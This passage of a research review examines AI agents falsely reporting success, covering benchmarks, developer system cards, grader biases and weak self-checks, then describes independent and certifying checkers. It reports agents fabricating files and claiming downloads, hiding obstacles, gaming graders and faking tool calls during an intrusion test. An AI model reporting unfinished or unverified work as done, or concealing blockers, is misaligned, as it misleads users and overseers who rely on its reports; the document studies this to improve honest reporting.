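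Yang and colleagues classify 56 of the overstated success claims as "intermediate results as functional proof". In these, the agent completed a step or passed a check, then presented this as proof that the whole thing works. In one case, a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode hung when the program started. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested it outside OpenCode, using a mock client. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should now start normally. The user tried it at once, and it hung again.

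The agent said nothing false about the test, but the test never involved the OpenCode services the plugin had to work with. This kind of gap is easier to overlook when the result is real than when it is invented. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have given the test result and added that startup in OpenCode was still unchecked.

False assurances also waste time. After a challenge, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and a median of 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time.

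### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own models

Recent *system cards*, the documents in which developers describe how a new model did in safety and capability tests, cover models' false claims about work. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a test in which a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and missing features. According to the blog Digital Applied (2026), Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model, wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

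In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs, or 73.6%. The two results can be consistent because a failing test leaves an error message for the model to summarise, whereas an unopened file leaves no trace. To notice the omission, the model has to compare what it did with what the user asked for. A model could probably become very good at reporting visible failures and still be poor at noticing work it never did.

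The June card also covers Anthropic's own everyday use of Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises this part, which draws on 886 internal sessions and describes six recurring patterns of failure. The patterns include skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and stating guesses as facts.

OpenAI tests for similar behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section on deceptive interactions with users, with one test on coding and another with a broken search tool. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two successors, released in November, took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The *GPT-6.2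 System Card* (2026) covers the subject in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

A model can leave out an obstacle without stating anything false, so the omission is closer to the third row of the OverclaimBench table than to the fourth, though the effect on the user may be much the same. The November result also shows that newer models do not improve on every measure of honest reporting, even when they improve on most.

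### Proposed causes

Researchers most often attribute these false reports to training that rewards the appearance of success. During training, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If the grader relies mainly on the final message, claiming to have done the work earns the same reward as doing it and takes less effort.

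Smyth and colleagues describe two ways training could lead a model to report success it has not achieved. In the first, the grader cannot tell whether the model finished a task or only claimed to, so training directly reinforces false claims. In the second, the training tasks are so easy that the model always does what it reports. A model that has learned to finish its work then behaves the same as one that has learned to report that it has finished, and the two behave differently only later, on long or tedious tasks. OverclaimBench cannot show which explanation, if either, is right.

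The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI. As Smyth and colleagues recount, the company traced its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, but in OverclaimBench their reports were misleading in 205 of 219 incomplete runs (93.6%). Perhaps the training did not generalize from impossible tasks to tedious ones. Rewarding apparent success may also be only part of the cause.

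This explanation requires graders to prefer confident reports, and there is good evidence that some do. Advani had language models judge whether agents had completed their tasks. Three of the judges rated runs with confident closing messages 0.27 to 0.36 points higher, on a 0-to-1 scale, than runs with an honest admission, whatever the real outcome. When he rewrote honest admissions in a confident style, the verdict changed in roughly 20–25% of cases. A model trained with such a judge would lose reward by admitting failure.

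Yang and colleagues cite a case where training seems to have encouraged a model to claim success. Qwen-AgentWorld learns to predict what a software tool will return. During training, it began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. This is one case, and the system was predicting tool outputs rather than reporting on its own work.

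Human graders have biases too. Aditya Singhal, who works on agents at Amazon, told Nolan that reviewers favoured longer answers because they looked more thorough. Long answers cost more, so developers then pushed models to be concise. He said that pushing hard enough makes models do less than the user asked without saying so. This could explain why models leave work unfinished, but not why they then report it as finished.

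Obstacles are another proposed trigger for false reports of success. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from 2025 or earlier 200 tasks in which something in the environment, such as a broken reading tool or a missing file, blocked the work. In one example, the user asks for the World Health Organization's malaria report for 2023, but the agent has no working download tool. A deceptive agent writes a document itself, saves it under the requested name and reports a successful download, rather than telling the user about the problem as an honest agent would. When the requested document did not exist online, the models fabricated a file in 45% of tasks on average.

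Small changes to the set-up had large effects. For three of the models, the rate of deception was between 47.5% and 72.5% when the answer could take any form, and between 87.5% and 95% when the instructions prescribed a format. A prescribed format may leave no obvious place to mention a failure. When Guo and colleagues gave the agent a tool for reporting failure, file fabrication in the missing-document tasks fell from 62.5% to 27.5%. Explicit instructions to be honest also helped, but the rate of deception stayed between 25% and 50% for the three models tested.

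Obstacles and the lack of an easy way to report them clearly contribute to false reports of success. They cannot be the whole cause, because every task in OverclaimBench was feasible and nothing stopped the agents from opening the remaining files.

The evidence on task difficulty gives no simple rule for when models falsely claim success. Smyth and colleagues note that the evaluator METR found the most cheating on its hardest tasks, which fits the idea that false claims are more likely when the work takes more effort. In AppWorld, however, false success made up 88.2% of failures with a status entry on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. On the easy tasks, agents often claimed success after very few steps. The two findings may not conflict, because the AppWorld models are old and METR counted a broader kind of misconduct.

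The last possible cause is delegation. Many coding agents can hand parts of a job to *subagents*, which are separate runs of a model that send back a summary of their work. The main agent may then pass on the summary without checking it, and Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5 that this model sometimes does so. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of delegation with 1,200 further runs of six models. They required subagents in half of the runs and prohibited them in the other half.

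Delegation led to more complete reviews. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100% for the GPT models. Some of the rise could be a selection effect. If subagents complete the reviews that an agent would otherwise have honestly described as partial, a larger share of the remaining incomplete reviews will be misleading even if no agent has become less honest. The experiment still shows that better coverage alone does not make reports about the remaining gaps reliable.

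### Why a false claim is not proof of deception

The rates above compare a claim with a database, a transcript or a body of evidence. They do not measure belief or purpose, so they do not show that a model deceived anyone in the ordinary sense of saying something it did not believe so that somebody else would believe it. Smyth and colleagues chose their definition so that nobody would have to judge intent.

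A model can be recorded as falsely claiming success without intending to deceive. A main agent may trust a subagent's false summary and never see the evidence against it. OverclaimBench still counts this as a contradiction, because it pools the records of all the agents in a run. The AppWorld designs that always wrote "success" were not assessing their work. A grader can also wrongly reject correct work, which makes an accurate claim of success look false.

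The text of a model's reasoning gives some further evidence on whether a false report is a mistake or concealment, and the evidence is mixed. In Qwen3-Max-Thinking's false successes, Advani found that the model gave reasons why an action should have worked, did not check whether it had, and went on to inform the customer. This looks more like a bad inference than a lie. Guo and colleagues show an agent that noted in its reasoning that a file seemed not to exist online, decided to write the contents itself, and then reported success without mentioning the problem. Because the model had stated the obstacle before leaving it out of its answer, this is considerably stronger evidence of concealment than a mismatch alone. It is still unclear whether the model meant to mislead the user or just to produce the requested file.

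Other evidence shows that models can do worse. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model goes along with instructions to assert claims it knows to be false more often than recent Claude models do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from that incident contained clear signs of faked tool calls. These agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts. Both cases are very different from an ordinary report on a file review, so they show what models can do rather than what they usually do.

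Models also admit gaps fairly often. In tau2-bench, honest failures (753) outnumbered false successes (616), though mainly because of the telecom tasks. In OverclaimBench, Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews without special instructions to be honest. GPT-5 fabricated no files in the tasks where the requested document didn't exist, while most other models fabricated files in about half of them.

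Models' admissions of partial failure appear to be trustworthy. In AgentSWE, all nine reports that the records contradicted had claimed completion. Wang, Qian and colleagues found no contradiction in any report of partial failure.

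## Why a model's own check can pass a wrong answer

A false claim of success often follows a check that passed. Usually this is a *self-check*, which the model designs and runs on its own answer, for example by writing a few tests for its program. Self-checks catch many errors, but a mistake in the model's code or in its reading of the task can affect the answer and the check in the same way, so that they agree even though both are wrong.

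### Grading the first complete answer

An agent's final grade can't show how good its self-check was, because the agent may have repaired its answer after the check. In a study from September 2026, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, avoided this problem by grading the first complete answer instead. They studied ten *terminal agents*, which work by entering commands in a computer's command line, on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench2.1, a version of Terminal-Bench. Each agent attempted every task three times. The method had three steps:

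1. Three language models read each transcript and marked the earliest point at which the agent had a complete candidate. They also recorded whether the agent's next round of checks showed an error, showed none or gave no usable result. The majority decided.
2. The researchers started a fresh environment, repeated the agent's recorded commands up to that point and ran the official grader on the result.
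3. They compared the grade with the result of the agent's own check.

The replays gave a valid grade in 98% of cases. The labels are less certain, because the three models' accuracy was between 77% and 87% on 20 human-reviewed transcripts.

Two labelling rules also affect the results. A check counted as passed even if it was narrow, such as confirming only that a file existed. A check counted as showing an error if its output clearly contradicted the task, even if the agent at first overlooked the contradiction.

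| Measure | Definition | Average of the ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Checks attempted | Share of complete candidates that the agent checked | 99.53% |
| Usable results | Share of attempted checks that showed either an error or no error | 99.36% |
| Detection rate | Share of wrong candidates for which the check showed an error | 61.43% |
| Pass rate | Share of right candidates for which the check showed no error | 90.25% |
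| Reliability of an error | Share of candidates with a reported error that were wrong | 92.65% |
| Reliability of a pass | Share of passed candidates that were right | 51.52% |
| Repair rate | Share of detected errors after which the final answer was right | 49.36% |

The agents checked nearly every candidate, even though their basic instructions did not tell them to test their work. But the checks missed almost four in ten wrong candidates, and the agents repaired only half of the errors they did detect.

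In one successful case, GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n for the proof checker Coq, and its first attempt contained a faulty step. The agent ran Coq, which reported the step, then rewrote the proof and ran Coq again without errors. This was a good check because Coq's rules determined whether the proof was valid, so the agent's own idea of a valid proof didn't matter. An explicit error message is also hard to overlook. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers made the agents' tools fail. The agents pointed out the problem 91% of the time when a tool returned an explicit error, but only 59% of the time when it returned a wrong but believable value.

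### What a pass is worth

Only about half of the candidates that passed the check were correct, even though the check passed 90% of the correct ones. Most first candidates (68%) were wrong, so even a moderate rate of false passes let many wrong ones through.

Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. Let p be the share of candidates that are right before any check, c the share of right candidates that pass, and d the share of wrong candidates that the check detects. A wrong candidate then passes with probability 1 − d, and

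P(right | pass) = cp / (cp + (1 − d)(1 − p))

Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidates are right, and c = 0.9025 and d = 0.6143, the averages above. About 271 of the right candidates pass, and so do about 270 of the 700 wrong ones. A candidate that passes therefore has about a 50% chance of being right. If 800 of the 1,000 are right, about 722 right and 77 wrong candidates pass, and the chance rises to about 90%.

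| Candidates right before the check | Chance that a passed candidate is right | Chance that a candidate with a reported error is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 98% |
| 30% | 50% | 94% |
| 50% | 70% | 86% |
| 80% | 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 98% | 25% |

A pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by c / (1 − d), or about 2.3, whatever the starting odds. The last column shows that if a model is nearly always right and its checks have these error rates, most of the errors the checks report are false alarms.

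These figures are approximate because they combine averages over ten quite different models and ignore the few checks with no usable result. When applied to each model separately, the formula gives a result within one percentage point of the measured value for all ten. Four of these models are shown here.

| Model | First candidates right | Wrong candidates detected | Right candidates passed | Passed candidates right, measured | Passed candidates right, by the formula |
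|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 92.6% | 29.8% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 91.5% | 55.8% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 91.5% | 64.2% | 63.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 89.8% | 67.3% | 67.4% |

GPT-5.5 caught a smaller share of its own errors than Qwen3.5-9B, a much weaker model, did. An answer that passed GPT-5.5's check was still twice as likely to be right, because four times as many of its first candidates were right. Stronger models may have lower detection rates because the errors they still make are harder to spot. Errors on harder tasks may also be harder to spot, so putting a model's overall success rate into the formula would give an unreliable result for an unusually hard problem.

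A pass at the end of a run seems to be even weaker evidence that the answer is right. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build software features in several stages, without telling them whether earlier stages had passed the hidden tests. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of stages that ended with a failing self-test. A likely reason is that agents keep repairing their code until their own tests pass, so the errors that remain are mostly ones those tests can't detect.

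The fact that an agent ran a check is poor evidence that its answer is correct. In *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, a post for the AI data company Turing, Park (2026) looked at 3,600 attempts at 45 hard tasks. Agents had run a validation command in 76.4% of the successful attempts and 76.8% of the failed ones. In about two-thirds of the failures, the agent had run its own checks, read them as passing and declared success.

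### Checks that reuse the faulty code

One of the faulty programs for the twelve-divisor problem, whose shortcut for primes tests only division by 2, 3 and 5, prints 90. Suppose the model now checks 90 against R1 to R4, and to save effort calls the functions it has already written:

```python
def check(y):
    return (0 < y < 100 and divisors(y) == 12
            and prime(y - 1) and prime(y + 1))
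```

`check(90)` returns `True`. The number 90 has twelve divisors and 89 is prime, but the shortcut again misidentifies 91 as prime. Repeating the check would not change the result. Trial division by 2, 3, 5 and 7 rejects 90 because 91 is 7 × 13.

By Bayes' rule, if 30% of candidates are right, passing one check with the average rates above raises the chance that a candidate is right to 50%. If a second check had the same rates but made its errors independently, only about 15% of wrong candidates (0.386 × 0.386) would pass both, and passing both would raise the chance to 70%. Repeating the first check would leave it at 50%. Real second checks probably fall between these two cases, since even separately built checkers can make correlated errors.

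Shared errors also limit an otherwise perfect check. Suppose a check passes every right candidate and catches every wrong one except the 20% that share its error. If 300 of 1,000 candidates are right, the check passes those 300 and 140 wrong ones, so a candidate that passes has a 68% chance of being right. Adding more tests that call the same faulty function doesn't change this.

A model's tests may pass faulty code simply because the model had the code in view when it wrote them, even if it copied none of it. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests a model wrote after faulty code had a fault detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than tests it wrote independently. The tests' assertions often repeated the fault. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a related problem in a system that revises code and tests in turn. When a test fails, the agent has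 to decide whether the code or the test is wrong, and it may "correct" a valid test to fit bad code. In most of the system's failures, the code passed the system's own final tests but failed the hidden ones.

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, give some idea of how common shared errors are compared with other weaknesses. Their agents wrote programs for finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend and move. The researchers had language models examine the agents' own checks in all 249 cases where an agent's submitted program failed the benchmark's evaluation. The last column of the table below shows how each weakness would appear in a check of the wrong answer 90.

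| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of the 249 cases | Example for the answer 90 |
|---|---|---|
| They omit relevant cases or outputs | 73.1% | Count the divisors of 90 and ignore its neighbours |
| They test only general properties | 70.3% | Confirm that 89 and 91 are odd |
| They share an error or untested assumption with the program | 28.5% | Reuse the faulty prime test |
| The agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program | 12.0% | Expect "not prime" for 91, then change it to "prime" when the program disagrees |
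| The agent edited the program after the last check | 6.0% | Test the program, then add the shortcut and report the new output |
| They tolerate errors that are too large | 4.4% | Accept a neighbour with up to four divisors |

Many cases had several weaknesses, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The shares are also rough, since three judging models agreed on every label in only 104 of the cases and a fourth model decided the others. Still, narrow and overly general tests were clearly more common than shared errors. Some narrow tests may have the same cause as the shared errors, though, because a model that leaves a case out of its program will probably leave it out of its tests too.

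A model can also miss a fault in a checker it has written, even after testing it. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes generated checkers that imposed restrictions the task did not contain. In eight of the 16 checkers it examined, every valid solution the model used as a test happened to obey the extra restriction, so the model never saw its checker reject a valid solution. *VerifierBench* calls this "confirmatory self-testing".

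### Checks that repeat a misreading

Writing the check from scratch doesn't help if the model has misunderstood the task. Suppose it reads the twelve-divisor problem as asking for at least one prime neighbour instead of two. A correct program for the misread problem prints 96, because 97 is prime. If the model then wrote a new check with a correct prime test, 96 would still pass. Finding the error requires going back to the problem's wording.

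Hamdi and colleagues report that Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in a calculation of how metal hardens, then used the same interpretation to calculate the expected results for its tests. The program passed all of those tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

In one of Park's examples, a program's output had to stay the same however the computer divided the work between parallel tasks. The agent ran the program 100 times and correctly reported 100 identical outputs. But every run divided the work in the same way, so the runs didn't test the stated condition. The grader found that the output changed when the division did.

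A model can test every requirement and still pass a wrong answer if it misreads the requirements. In *FeatureArc*, stages passed the hidden tests more often when the agent's tests covered all the stated criteria than when they covered only some (54.9% against 42.1%), but 45% of the fully covered stages still failed. Wang, Wu and colleagues examined 239 stages that did not follow a failed stage, where the agent's tests covered every criterion and passed but the hidden tests found an error. In 54.4% of these, the cause was wrong logic or a misread specification.

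A review of 60 such stages suggests that the agent could have worked out what the hidden tests required. In 34 of them, a specification explicitly stated the first expectation that the agent's code failed to meet. In the other 26, the expectation followed from the specifications or from the existing code.

The clearest case of agents certifying their own failures comes from a study of *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools and decides when a run ends. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) read all 45 failed attempts by Kimi K3 at Terminal-Bench 4 tasks in a harness called openJiuwen. Thirty-five of the attempts ended with a final report, and all 35 reports contained a claim that the agent had verified every requirement. These attempts all come from one model in one harness, so the result may not carry over to others.

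In one task, an agent had to design a small game-console chip whose video output matched a reference pixel by pixel. The agent couldn't see the reference, so it wrote its own software model of the console and compared the chip's output with that. Real fixes reduced the mismatch to less than a hundredth of its original size. To remove the rest, the agent compared frame 60 of its software model with frame 40 of the chip's output, got a difference of zero, and took this as proof that the output was exact.

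The harness then asked the agent to check all the requirements again. The agent spent seven more turns checking with the same comparison and again reported an exact match, but the grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. In a different harness, the same model removed the remaining defect and passed every test. Li and colleagues found no case where the request to re-check decided the outcome in the pairs of runs they compared. Such a request prompts another check but gives the agent no new standard to check against.

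### Claims made without looking again

Sometimes the agent has evidence of the failure and does not use it. In three of the 35 runs with a final report, Kimi K3 had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something outside its own work, such as a fault in its test set-up. The grader then failed it on that point. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended with a failing self-test, and in 321 of them the agent said the failure was unrelated or had existed before. It had checked this by running the test on the original code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

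*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on 30 robot manipulation tasks in a simulator, such as setting up a row of dominoes or inserting a graphics card. The simulator's records determined whether each attempt had succeeded, and the agents never saw that result. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%.

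For 23 of the tasks, the researchers also asked whether the agents could have known. They showed GPT-6 Astra, in a fresh context, only the instructions and the last camera images the agent had received before its claim.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that the agent made without looking again | 69.7% | 92.1% |
| False claims that the fresh judge recognised from the same images | 70.2% | 80.9% |
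| True claims that the fresh judge confirmed | 95.4% | 98.7% |

Codex and the judge ran on the same model, so that model could detect most of these failures. In one attempt, Codex wrote that a domino had fallen but still reported the task as done. Perhaps an agent that has just carried out a plan assumes it worked, while a judge without that history has only the images to go on. The share of visible failures would probably be lower over all 30 tasks, because the researchers left out six where the last images don't clearly show the outcome.

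Checking each step did little to reduce false claims of completion. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks of whether each grasp and placement had worked. The share of Claude Code's failed attempts that ended in a claim of completion fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%, and the success rate stayed at 73.3%. A robot can pass the check on every grasp and placement and still leave a gap between dominoes that stops the chain.

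### What self-checks achieve

Checking is still worthwhile for agents. In the study by Luo and colleagues, 31.9% of first candidates were right, compared with 57.3% of final answers, an average gain of 25.4 percentage points. Each of the ten agents gained at least 14.6 points.

The first round of checks accounts for only part of the gain, about 19 points on average. This is the average across models of the share of first candidates that were wrong, multiplied by the detection rate and the repair rate. The rest of the gain probably comes from errors that the first round missed and the agent found later.

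Across the ten agents, final accuracy was also strongly correlated with repair rate (0.98). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because repaired answers count towards final accuracy and a more capable model is likely to do better on both measures.

Self-checks work best when they bring in new information. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that models reviewing their reasoning without outside feedback may fail to improve it or even make it worse, while methods that use feedback or separate questions do better. Even very little information can help. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the agent's earlier code. The agents' own tests barely reduced the chance that an error went unnoticed. When the agents learned only that verification had failed and got one attempt at a repair, they completed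 59% of chains, up from 51%. They could evidently repair some errors once they knew something was wrong, although the blind repairs also broke more of the code that had worked.

Training can improve what agents do after the first candidate. A weaker "student" model is often trained to imitate complete runs by a stronger "teacher". But the student then sees only how the teacher checks its own answers, which contain different mistakes from the student's. Luo and colleagues instead let the student work until it had a complete candidate. They then had the teacher, GLM-5.2, take over, with instructions to check the candidate against the original requirements, repair any defect and check again. One instruction forbids the kind of check that accepts 90: "A check must not derive the expected result from the implementation being checked."

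The researchers kept only the runs that passed the official grader and deleted the special instructions from them. They then trained the student only on the teacher's part of these runs, with about 7,500 examples for each model. The table shows the share of tasks solved. SWE-bench Verified tests whether the training carries over to a different kind of task.

| Student model | Benchmark | Before training | After imitating complete teacher runs | After the new method |
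|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | TerminalBench2.1 | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | TerminalBench2.1 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | TerminalBench2.1 | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Better checking explains only part of the improvement. On average, the share of correct first candidates rose by 5.5 points. The net gain after the first candidate rose by 7.2 points, but this figure combines better detection with better repair. It also seemed to matter whose mistakes the teacher corrected. When the researchers varied only the source of the first candidates, Qwen3.5-9B solved 33.3% of the tasks after training on its own candidates and 29.2% after training on the teacher's.

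## Building a checker for every requirement

To catch the mistakes that a self-check shares with the answer, one needs an *independent check*, which does not rely on the solver's code, its reading of the task or its report. One can build such a check in four steps:

1. List the requirements from the problem's original wording, including those that come in with words such as "largest", "all" or "only".
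2. Write a test for each requirement without the solver's code.
3. Run the tests on the exact final answer.
4. Report each requirement as passed, failed or not checked.

### The steps on the twelve-divisor problem

The first step gives five requirements for the twelve-divisor problem. The number y must be a positive whole number below the bound x (R1), have twelve divisors (R2) and lie between two primes (R3 and R4), and no larger number may meet these four requirements (R5).

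The faulty programs shown earlier counted divisors by trying every number up to n. The checker below works from the prime factorisation instead. For example, 72 = 2³ × 3². A divisor of 72 can contain zero to three 2s and zero to two 3s, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 divisors.

```python
def smallest_factor(n):
    d = 2
    while d * d <= n:
        if n % d == 0:
            return d
        d += 1
    return n

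def is_prime(n):
    return n > 1 and smallest_factor(n) == n

def count_divisors(n):
    total = 1
    while n > 1:
        p, power = smallest_factor(n), 0
        while n % p == 0:
            n, power = n // p, power + 1
        total *= power + 1
    return total

def tests(y, x):
    return {"R1": isinstance(y, int) and 0 < y < x,
            "R2": count_divisors(y) == 12,
            "R3": is_prime(y - 1),
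            "R4": is_prime(y + 1)}

def check(y, x):
    report = tests(y, x)
    report["R5"] = not any(all(tests(z, x).values())
                           for z in range(1, x) if z > y)
    return report
```

The function `tests` uses only the number itself and returns `True` four times for both 60 and 72, so only R5 distinguishes them. For 72, `check` searches the numbers from 73 to 99 and finds no larger solution, because 84, 90 and 96 each have a neighbour that isn't prime. For 60, the search finds 72, so R5 fails.

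The checker should read the value of y from the message the user receives, because checking the solver's variable would miss a copying error.

The verdict "not checked" is for tests that are missing or don't finish. If the sweep runs out of time at 90 without finding a failure, the numbers from 91 to 99 remain untested. The whole answer passes only if every requirement passes. One failure is enough to reject it, and in all other cases the verdict is undecided.

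A checker can have bugs too, so it needs tests. A good set of tests includes, for each requirement, a wrong answer that breaks only that requirement. The wrong answers from earlier work for this. With a bound of 100, 108 breaks only R1, 96 only R3, 90 only R4 and 60 only R5. With a bound of 105, 102 breaks only R2. The tests should also include several right answers, such as 72 for a bound of 100, 60 for 70 and 198 for 200, to catch a checker that imposes a restriction the task doesn't contain.

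### Cheap and expensive claims

It is usually easy to check that an object meets the stated conditions, but a claim that it is the best or the only one, or that none exists, also requires ruling out the alternatives. In one problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the goal is to place as few non-overlapping rectangular tiles as possible on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. An easy construction uses 4,048 tiles and the best one uses 2,112. A program that only looks for overlaps and counts uncovered squares accepts both, because it doesn't check whether fewer tiles would work.

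In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried this problem and 66 others with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. Its language model rewrites programs, an evaluator scores their output, and the best programs go into the next round. On the tiling problem, AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for grids whose side is a perfect square, but it did not prove them optimal, which is the harder part of the problem.

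Another of their problems shows how often a valid answer falls short of the best. It asks for N! (the product 1 × 2 × … × N) to be written as a product of N whole numbers, with the smallest of them as large as possible. For N = 4, the best answer is 24 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 3, with a smallest factor of 2. AlphaEvolve beat an earlier program for 20 values of N between 140 and 510, and anyone can confirm its factorisations by multiplying. Mathematicians later computed the exact optimum for each N and found that AlphaEvolve had reached it in ten cases and missed it in the other ten. For N = 460, for example, its smallest factor was 138 and the optimum was 141. All 20 factorisations were valid, so multiplying them out would not have shown which were optimal.

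### Certificates that replace a search

A certificate, also called a *witness*, can settle a claim that would otherwise need a long search. For example, the equation 72 − 60 = 12 shows that 72 and 60 have no common divisor greater than 12, because any number that divides both also divides their difference. This avoids having to try every number from 13 to 60. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) uses the greatest common divisor problem as its example because the extended form of Euclid's algorithm produces such an equation for any two numbers.

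McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm *certifying* if it returns a witness w with every output y. The checker receives x, y and w, and accepts if w proves that y is right for x. They add that the user must be able to see why w proves this, so a simple checker is not enough. The user does not need to know how the program found w, or why a witness exists for every input.

| Claim | Certificate | Why it is enough |
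|---|---|---|
| One can colour a network's points in two colours so that every link joins different colours | The colouring | The checker looks at each link |
| No such colouring exists | A closed loop with an odd number of links | Colours must alternate along the loop, and an odd loop would give its first point both colours |
| A set of separate pairs of linked points is as large as possible | An equally large set of points that touches every link | Each pair uses up at least one of these points |
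| A logic formula has no solution | A list of steps that ends in a contradiction | Each step follows from earlier lines |

The third row covers many scheduling problems. Suppose every possible pairing of colleagues includes Ana or Ben. Then at most two pairs can work at once, so a schedule with two pairs is optimal, however many people there are. This kind of certificate does not always exist. If three colleagues can all pair with each other, only one pair can work at once, but it takes two people to cover all three possible pairings.

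R5 also has a short certificate. If y lies directly between two primes above 3, both primes are odd, so y is even. One of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3, and neither prime can be, so y is a multiple of 3 and therefore of 6. The multiples of 6 from 73 to 99 are 78, 84, 90 and 96, and each is next to a composite number: 77 = 7 × 11, 85 = 5 × 17, 91 = 7 × 13 and 95 = 5 × 19. The checker now needs four multiplications instead of a sweep, but the user has to follow the argument about multiples of 6.

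For logic formulas, a *SAT solver* looks for true or false values that make the formula true. Any values it finds serve as the certificate. If it reports that none exist, it can supply a *proof log*. For example, suppose the formula consists of the four statements "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or c" and "not a or not c". The first two together give "a" and the last two give "not a", which is a contradiction. A checker confirms these three steps without trying the eight combinations of values. Real logs can be enormous, but each step is simple. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) reports that such certificates have allowed proof assistants, the family of programs that includes Lean, to use outside solvers. Neither a solver's answer nor a proof log shows whether the formula correctly translates the problem's wording.

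A bug in LEDA, a library of network algorithms, helped make the case for certificates. The library's first releases included a test of whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines. According to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019), the test rejected some networks that can be drawn this way. Around 1995, the developers adopted certificates and rewrote all the library's algorithms. The new test returns either a drawing without crossings or a small part of the network that makes such a drawing impossible.

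Producing a certificate can take a lot of computation even when checking it is easy. A *sorting network* is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any inputs in order, and proving that no shorter sequence works requires a very large search. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp built a formally verified checker for such proofs on up to eight inputs. It took hints from an untrusted program on more than 1.6 million hard subproblems and checked them. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) extended the approach to larger networks. Recording a certificate during the search would have needed too much memory, so the program constructed one afterwards from the search's final state, which took significant extra computation.

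McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for most problems in an introductory course. They also proved that every deterministic program has a certifying version that is about as fast, but their construction is artificial and needs a formal proof that the program is correct. For a new problem, somebody still has to think of a useful certificate.

### Checks that use random numbers

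Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, dealt with programs that return only an answer. Their checkers may run the program again on other inputs and compare the results. A standard example is *graph isomorphism*, the question whether two networks G and H are the same apart from the names of their points. If the program says yes and supplies the matching of names, the checker applies it and compares. If the program says no, the checker does the following:

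1. It tosses a coin and copies G for heads or H for tails.
2. It shuffles the names in the copy.
3. It asks the program whether the copy is isomorphic to G.

If G and H differ, a correct program answers yes after heads and no after tails. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no information about the toss, so the program's answer matches it only half the time. After k tosses, a false "no" passes with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. The method also shows why Blum and Kannan allowed a checker to reject a right answer, since a program that is right about G and H but wrong about one of the shuffled copies fails the test.

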